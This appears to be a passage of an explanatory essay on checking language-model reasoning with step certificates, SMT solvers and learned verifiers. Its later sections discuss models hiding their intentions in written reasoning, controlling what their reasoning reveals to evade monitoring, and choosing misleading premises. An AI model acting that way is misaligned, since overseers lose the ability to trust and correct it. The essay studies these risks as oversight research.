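A checker's scores have to be sharp as well as calibrated, which means that many of them are close to 0 or 1. In this example 65 of the 100 answers are correct, so a checker that scored every answer 0.65 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because every answer would need a strong check.

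In an experiment with small Sudoku puzzles, a model that used a strong check at every step solved 44.2 per cent of them, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the two-threshold method, it solved 43.1 per cent with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and with the weak check alone it solved 33.6 per cent. The method reduced the number of strong checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive. It reached 60 per cent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 per cent with 2.8 when every step received a strong check.

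Training a prover to get high scores can make those scores poorly calibrated. If four more wrong answers got into the top group of 50, the penalty for accepting that group would rise from 20 to 100, and the policy would do worse than checking everything. The method in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* therefore doesn't assume calibrated scores. It sends a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject to the strong check, and raises the upper threshold when a sampled answer above that threshold is wrong. Over a long run, this keeps the share of wrong answers that it accepts close to a limit the user chooses. But the limit applies to the average, so it offers little protection if a single wrong acceptance could be disastrous.

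### Let another model write the certificate

One model can find the answer and another can write the certificate, so the model that finds answers doesn't also have to be good at explaining them. If the checker is sound, nobody has to trust either model, just as nobody has to trust a SAT solver or the program that adds hints to its proof. A trained checker may not be sound, so users can add strong checks where its score is doubtful and on a random sample of the rest.

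Separating the jobs also removes a reason to train the solver to make its written reasoning look good. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. That would make the reasoning a less reliable record of how the model found the answer.

The translator needs a stricter test than repeating the solver's answer. The test Yu and colleagues used would probably have caught the missing addition in the library problem. With the final answer removed, the translator's steps end at 126. A reader without the question would probably guess 126, while a reader with the question could work out that the total is 168.

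## Model reasoning written as separately checked steps

The translator could drop an addition from the library problem because it didn't have to cite the earlier lines that each new line used. Leslie Lamport devised a stricter format for human mathematicians. His *How to Write a Proof* (1993) presents a proof as a numbered list of steps. Each step must cite the facts and earlier steps it uses. Each step also has its own proof, which can be a sentence or another numbered list one level down, so readers can check the steps they doubt and skip the other proofs.

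*How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport) says the purpose of writing a proof as separate steps is to make false statements harder to prove. This seems to be needed, since *Making Math More Rigorous* (Lamport, 2022) cites evidence that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. Few mathematicians have adopted the format, and a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* reports that even a friendly audience wasn't ready to try it. Writing out every step is a lot of work for a person, but a language model can do it in seconds.

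### An everyday argument in steps

Suppose Maya has a clinic appointment at 11:00. A friend says, "Take the 9:40 train. It takes 50 minutes and the clinic is ten minutes' walk from the station, so you'll be on time." In Lamport's style, the argument looks like this:

| Label | Claim | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 9:40 train takes 50 minutes | timetable |
| B | The walk takes 10 minutes | map |
| C | The appointment is at 11:00 | clinic's letter |
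| 1 | Maya reaches the station at 10:30 | A |
| 2 | Maya reaches the clinic at 10:40 | 1, B |
| 3 | Maya is on time | 2, C |

Step 1 looks harmless, but someone who doubts it can open it:

| Label | Claim | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Maya catches the train | nothing listed |
| 1.2 | The train runs on time | nothing listed |
| 1.3 | 50 minutes after 9:40 is 10:30 | arithmetic |

A program can check 1.3. The other two are assumptions the friend never mentioned. The numbered version also shows that 1.2 is stronger than necessary, because Maya will still be on time if the train is up to 20 minutes late.

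### VeriCoT: a solver checks each step

VeriCoT applies a similar method to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, describe the procedure for each step:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what VeriCoT has already accepted, or contradicts it. Z3 is an SMT solver, which extends the methods of SAT solvers to numbers, functions and other objects.
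3. If the formula does neither, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 then tests the formula again.
4. VeriCoT reports an error if the step contradicts something, still doesn't follow ("ungrounded") or has no translation into the solver's language ("untranslatable").

To test whether a formula follows, Z3 looks for a case where everything accepted so far is true and the formula is false. If there is no such case, the formula follows.

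In one example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023:

| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise that supports it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, a parent | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age is at most the current year minus the birth year | common sense |
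| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | document |
| Charlie qualifies | no new premise | |

If the second step had said "at most 15", it would have been ungrounded by Feng and colleagues' definitions, because someone who is at most 18 may or may not be at most 15. VeriCoT rejects both ungrounded and contradictory steps, so it would have rejected this one either way. Feng and colleagues write that it would have reported a contradiction, but that would require another premise that puts a lower limit on Charlie's age.

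Z3 can also accept a step without verifying its conclusion. In another example, the last step concludes that a mouse visits a rabbit, but the formula Z3 checks is only that if the mouse is big, and big animals visit the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit. That formula is true whether or not the mouse visits the rabbit, so Z3 would have accepted it even if the conclusion were false. In this case, the conclusion does follow from the puzzle's rules.

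Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. The last column follows from their other figures:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

The check is clearly informative for logic puzzles, whose rules are all in the question. For biomedical questions, the user can learn almost nothing about the answer from it, because only 86 of the 340 chains passed and a gap of four points could easily be chance. These figures measure whether the final answers were correct, not whether the accepted reasoning was valid.

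Revising the reasoning in response to the errors raised the pass rates to 60.1, 33.4 and 25.2 per cent, but changed overall accuracy by less than two points on each set. One revision is a little worrying. VeriCoT couldn't translate a remark that a tax question "might" involve issues of jurisdiction, so the model deleted the remark and the reasoning passed. The remark didn't affect that answer, but in other cases a lawyer might want to see such a caveat.

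VeriCoT doesn't meet the de Bruijn criterion, because it returns the premises, formulas and errors but no proof that a small program could check. Users have to trust Z3, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to determine correctly whether a formula follows. The formulas are in a standard language, SMT-LIB, so a sceptic could run a different solver on them, but that solver would also be a large program. It would be better for the solver to export a proof, as SAT solvers do.

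### Sequent-Prover: a model that learns to use the solver

VeriCoT checks reasoning after a model has written it, whereas *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to use Z3 while they reason. The model writes an SMT-LIB program, runs it, reads the result and corrects its mistakes, for up to ten rounds.

The model has to learn to send Z3 the right query. Suppose the premises establish that Charlie is at most 18, and the claim is that Charlie is at most 15. If Z3 checks whether the premises and the claim can all be true together, it will find that they can, but this shows only that the claim is possible. To prove the claim, the model must have Z3 check whether the premises can be true while the claim is false. Here they can, since Charlie could be 17, so the claim doesn't follow. If they couldn't, the claim would be proved, provided that the premises don't contradict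 each other. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so with them the same check would let the model prove any claim.

To create training data, Ganguly and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempt logic puzzles and law-school admission questions with Z3. They kept 10,785 attempts that reached the correct answer and included a successful Z3 program that was neither trivial nor unrelated to the question. They trained three smaller models to imitate these attempts, and then to prefer them to attempts that failed or used Z3 badly. They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks:

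| Model size (parameters) | Correct attempts | Problems with all four attempts correct | Z3 runs that answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% | 12.3% → 35.3% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% | 22.7% → 40.0% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% | 25.0% → 49.1% |

Training made the smallest model much more consistent. Learning to use the solver seems to matter. On five harder benchmarks, a version that imitated the full attempts solved 40.9 per cent of problems on all four tries, compared with 12.6 per cent for a version trained only on the final answers.

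The rise in "no" answers suggests that the models more often tried to prove their claims instead of just showing that the claims were possible. But it doesn't show what share of the final answers the models proved, because one attempt can include several runs and some puzzles only require finding a solution.

The benchmarks also include trivia and medical questions, where the model has to supply facts that aren't in the question. Z3 can show that an answer follows from those facts, but not that they are true. It also can't check whether the program represents the question correctly. Ganguly and colleagues test this mainly by looking for the question's words in the program, which they admit is permissive.

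Sequent-Prover doesn't meet the de Bruijn criterion either. When Z3 finds a solution, it can supply the values, and a simple program can often check them. When Z3 reports that no solution exists, checking that answer requires a proof, as it does with a SAT solver, but Sequent-Prover records only Z3's verdict. Users therefore need a solver to check these "no" answers, which are the ones that would count as proofs.

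### Four other ways to divide the work

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) has a model write its arithmetic as operations on numbers with units, so a program can reject a step that adds dollars to a number of raspberries. In Automath, the type of a proof is the statement it proves, but a type in Perrier's system is only something like "whole number of raspberries". Types alone can't catch 6 + 7 = 14, because 13 and 14 have the same type.

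Perrier's system also accepts incomplete arguments. Even its strict setting requires only 80 per cent of the steps to satisfy their conditions, plus a connected path from the premises to the answer. On 199 school problems, 91.6 per cent of the attempts that passed this setting were correct, compared with 42.4 per cent of those that failed. Perrier also reports that the more lenient setting raised accuracy from 19.6 to 69.8 per cent, but the comparison may not have been fair, because 19.6 per cent is very low for GPT-5 on such problems.

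*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires each step to state two premises, a rule and a conclusion. A program applies the rule to the premises and scores how closely the model's conclusion matches the result. The rules belong to Non-Axiomatic Logic, which attaches a degree of confidence to every statement and allows informed guesses. For example, "robins are birds" and "robins are small" support "birds are small" with reduced confidence. A conclusion can therefore be false even if the step gets a perfect score. The experiments used small models on two-step problems, and in many settings fewer than a fifth of the answers were valid.

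*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking by type of step. A program reruns calculations and confirms that steps refer only to earlier ones, while a language model judges deductions and assumptions. The program checked 80.7 per cent of the calculation steps in competition mathematics but only 2.8 per cent of those in puzzles about family relationships.

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) comes closest to the de Bruijn criterion. A model writes an outline with steps such as "split into two cases", and a small kernel turns it into exact statements to prove. The system accepts an outside solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate that a small checker has confirmed. The system starts from formal statements, so it doesn't have to translate prose. Kommuru and colleagues report that it proved 92.2 per cent of miniF2F, a set of competition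 problems. Many of those problems involve real numbers, but the kernel they describe handles logic and whole-number arithmetic, so it is unclear how the system achieved this score.

| System | What a program checks | What a model decides | De Bruijn criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | whether each formula follows | translation and premises | no, relies on Z3 |
| Sequent-Prover | the questions the model puts to Z3 | translation, premises and questions | no, relies on Z3 |
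| Typed Chain-of-Thought | operations, units and links between steps | translation | no, accepts incomplete proofs |
| PCRLLM | how closely each step follows a rule | translation and premises | no, gives a score, not a proof |
| VeryTrace | calculations, references and some constraints | deductions and assumptions | only for the mechanical checks |
| ProofSketcher | every step | the outline | yes, by design |

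### What a 1 per cent error rate does to 50 steps

Suppose a checker misjudges 1 per cent of steps and its errors are independent. It judges all 50 steps of an argument correctly with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so it misjudges at least one step in about 39 per cent of such arguments.

If all the steps are valid, any misjudgement makes the checker reject a good argument. If exactly one step is false, the checker accepts the argument only if it misses that step and passes the other 49. This happens about 0.6 per cent of the time, so a single acceptance is still fairly good evidence. But a prover that submits 100 different arguments, each with one false step, has about a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

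Length is more dangerous if the checker guides the reasoning as the model writes it. Suppose that half of the model's proposed steps are valid, and that it proposes new ones until the checker accepts one. Without a checker, its chance of writing 50 valid steps in a row would be about one in a million billion. With the checker, 99 per cent of accepted steps are valid, so about 61 per cent of finished arguments have no false steps. The other 39 per cent contain at least one false step that the checker accepted.

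Checking each step three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the 39 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, but only if errors in the three checks were independent. A model that misjudges a step once will probably misjudge it again.

Measured error rates can be much higher than 1 per cent. On a set of school problems, VeryTrace's verifier accepted 9.7 per cent of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of good ones. Those rates seem to be for whole solutions, so they shouldn't be compounded over steps.

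### Accepting a false step or rejecting a valid one

When a model can try again, rejecting a valid step only wastes time, but accepting a false one can spoil everything that follows. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of learned checkers that counts accepted false steps (soundness mistakes) separately from rejected valid ones (completeness mistakes). After each argument, an expert identifies the first false step, if any, and the checker learns from this.

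Their results show that never accepting a false step can require a checker to reject many valid ones. Suppose a checker is told that exactly one of 100 rules is invalid, but not which one. If it must never accept a false step, it has to reject each rule the first time it appears, and may reject 99 valid steps before the invalid rule is identified. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every step until the expert points out a false one. That identifies the invalid rule, so the checker makes only one mistake in total.

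Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a false step can cause. One mistake is acceptable if the checker is learning on practice problems, but not if the mistake leads to the approval of a dangerous dose of a drug.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that a learned checker can turn a weak reasoner into a reliable one, as in the example with 50 steps. The reasoner needs only a modest chance of producing a valid next step, and different models can supply different steps. The rate of wrong finished arguments depends on the checker's soundness mistakes, while its completeness mistakes mainly leave more arguments unfinished.

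The theory assumes that the expert is always right and that the set of possible checkers includes a perfect one. It also assumes that someone can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. These assumptions are reasonable for algebra but less so for law or medicine, where experts disagree.

### A valid argument from a false premise

If Maya's friend used the weekday timetable and today is Sunday, Maya may be late even if every step of the argument is valid. Logic alone can't determine whether a train is running. Z3 could check the times, but someone has to make sure they come from the right timetable.

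Incomplete definitions raise a similar problem. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that lets an AI agent change files only if the change meets written conditions that Lean can check. In a test, the system blocked 67 per cent of the planted unsafe actions, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28 per cent. The system missed the rest because its conditions were incomplete.

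Relevance is even harder to check, because a reader sees only the premises the argument uses. If another paragraph of the document about benefits excluded children who work full time, VeriCoT could still accept Charlie's case without mentioning that paragraph.

One proposal is to list every assumption. Koomullil does this in Lean by declaring each unproved one, such as "this passage supports this claim", as a named axiom. The command that reveals a "sorry" then prints all of these axioms. Users can see what they are relying on, but Lean doesn't check whether the axioms are true.

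Another approach is to cite a source for each premise and check the premise against it. In Koomullil's test, a model compared the claims in an answer with the source documents. It caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of answers. A method based on similar wording wrongly blocked 26.6 per cent when set to catch every contradiction. The result is promising, but Koomullil revised the hypotheses over several versions of the test, and planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones. The check also can't help if the source is wrong.

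Zhong and colleagues reduce the risk of missing conditions by having a model extract the facts and constraints from the question before it sees the reasoning, so it can't leave out a constraint to make the reasoning look valid. This raised accuracy on planning problems from 88.4 to 94.7 per cent, but made little difference on the other tasks.

The last proposal is human review. Li and colleagues leave users to accept or reject each premise. They admit this is inconvenient, and they didn't test how well people do it. Feng and colleagues instead used a model as the judge, and it rated 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the subject. Even if the judge was right, an argument with five such premises, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being acceptable, would have only a 59 per cent chance of having no unacceptable premises. There is much better evidence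 that software can list premises than that people will notice the false ones.

### When models don't show their reasoning

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that the models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

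This is a serious problem for monitoring, which depends on the written reasoning to show what a model is doing and why. Certificates are less affected, because a model can solve the task internally and write the steps afterwards.

That protection covers only the steps that a sound checker can decide. A model that controls what it shows could still choose a misleading premise or leave out an inconvenient fact, and the certificate would not show why.

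### Show people the steps that no program can settle

A model should mark which steps a program can check and which depend on somebody's judgement. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, and a fallible checker has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each one. If it judges all 50, the chance of at least one misjudgement is 39 per cent. If a sound program settles 45 of them and the fallible checker judges only the other five, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The people responsible can also give those five steps far more attention than they could give all 50.

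They need to see each of those steps with its source, the conclusion that depends on it and any obvious reason to doubt it. A single "verified" label would hide these details. For Maya, the useful output is "You'll be on time if you catch the 9:40 and it is no more than 20 minutes late", with a link to today's timetable. The arithmetic can stay hidden unless she opens it.
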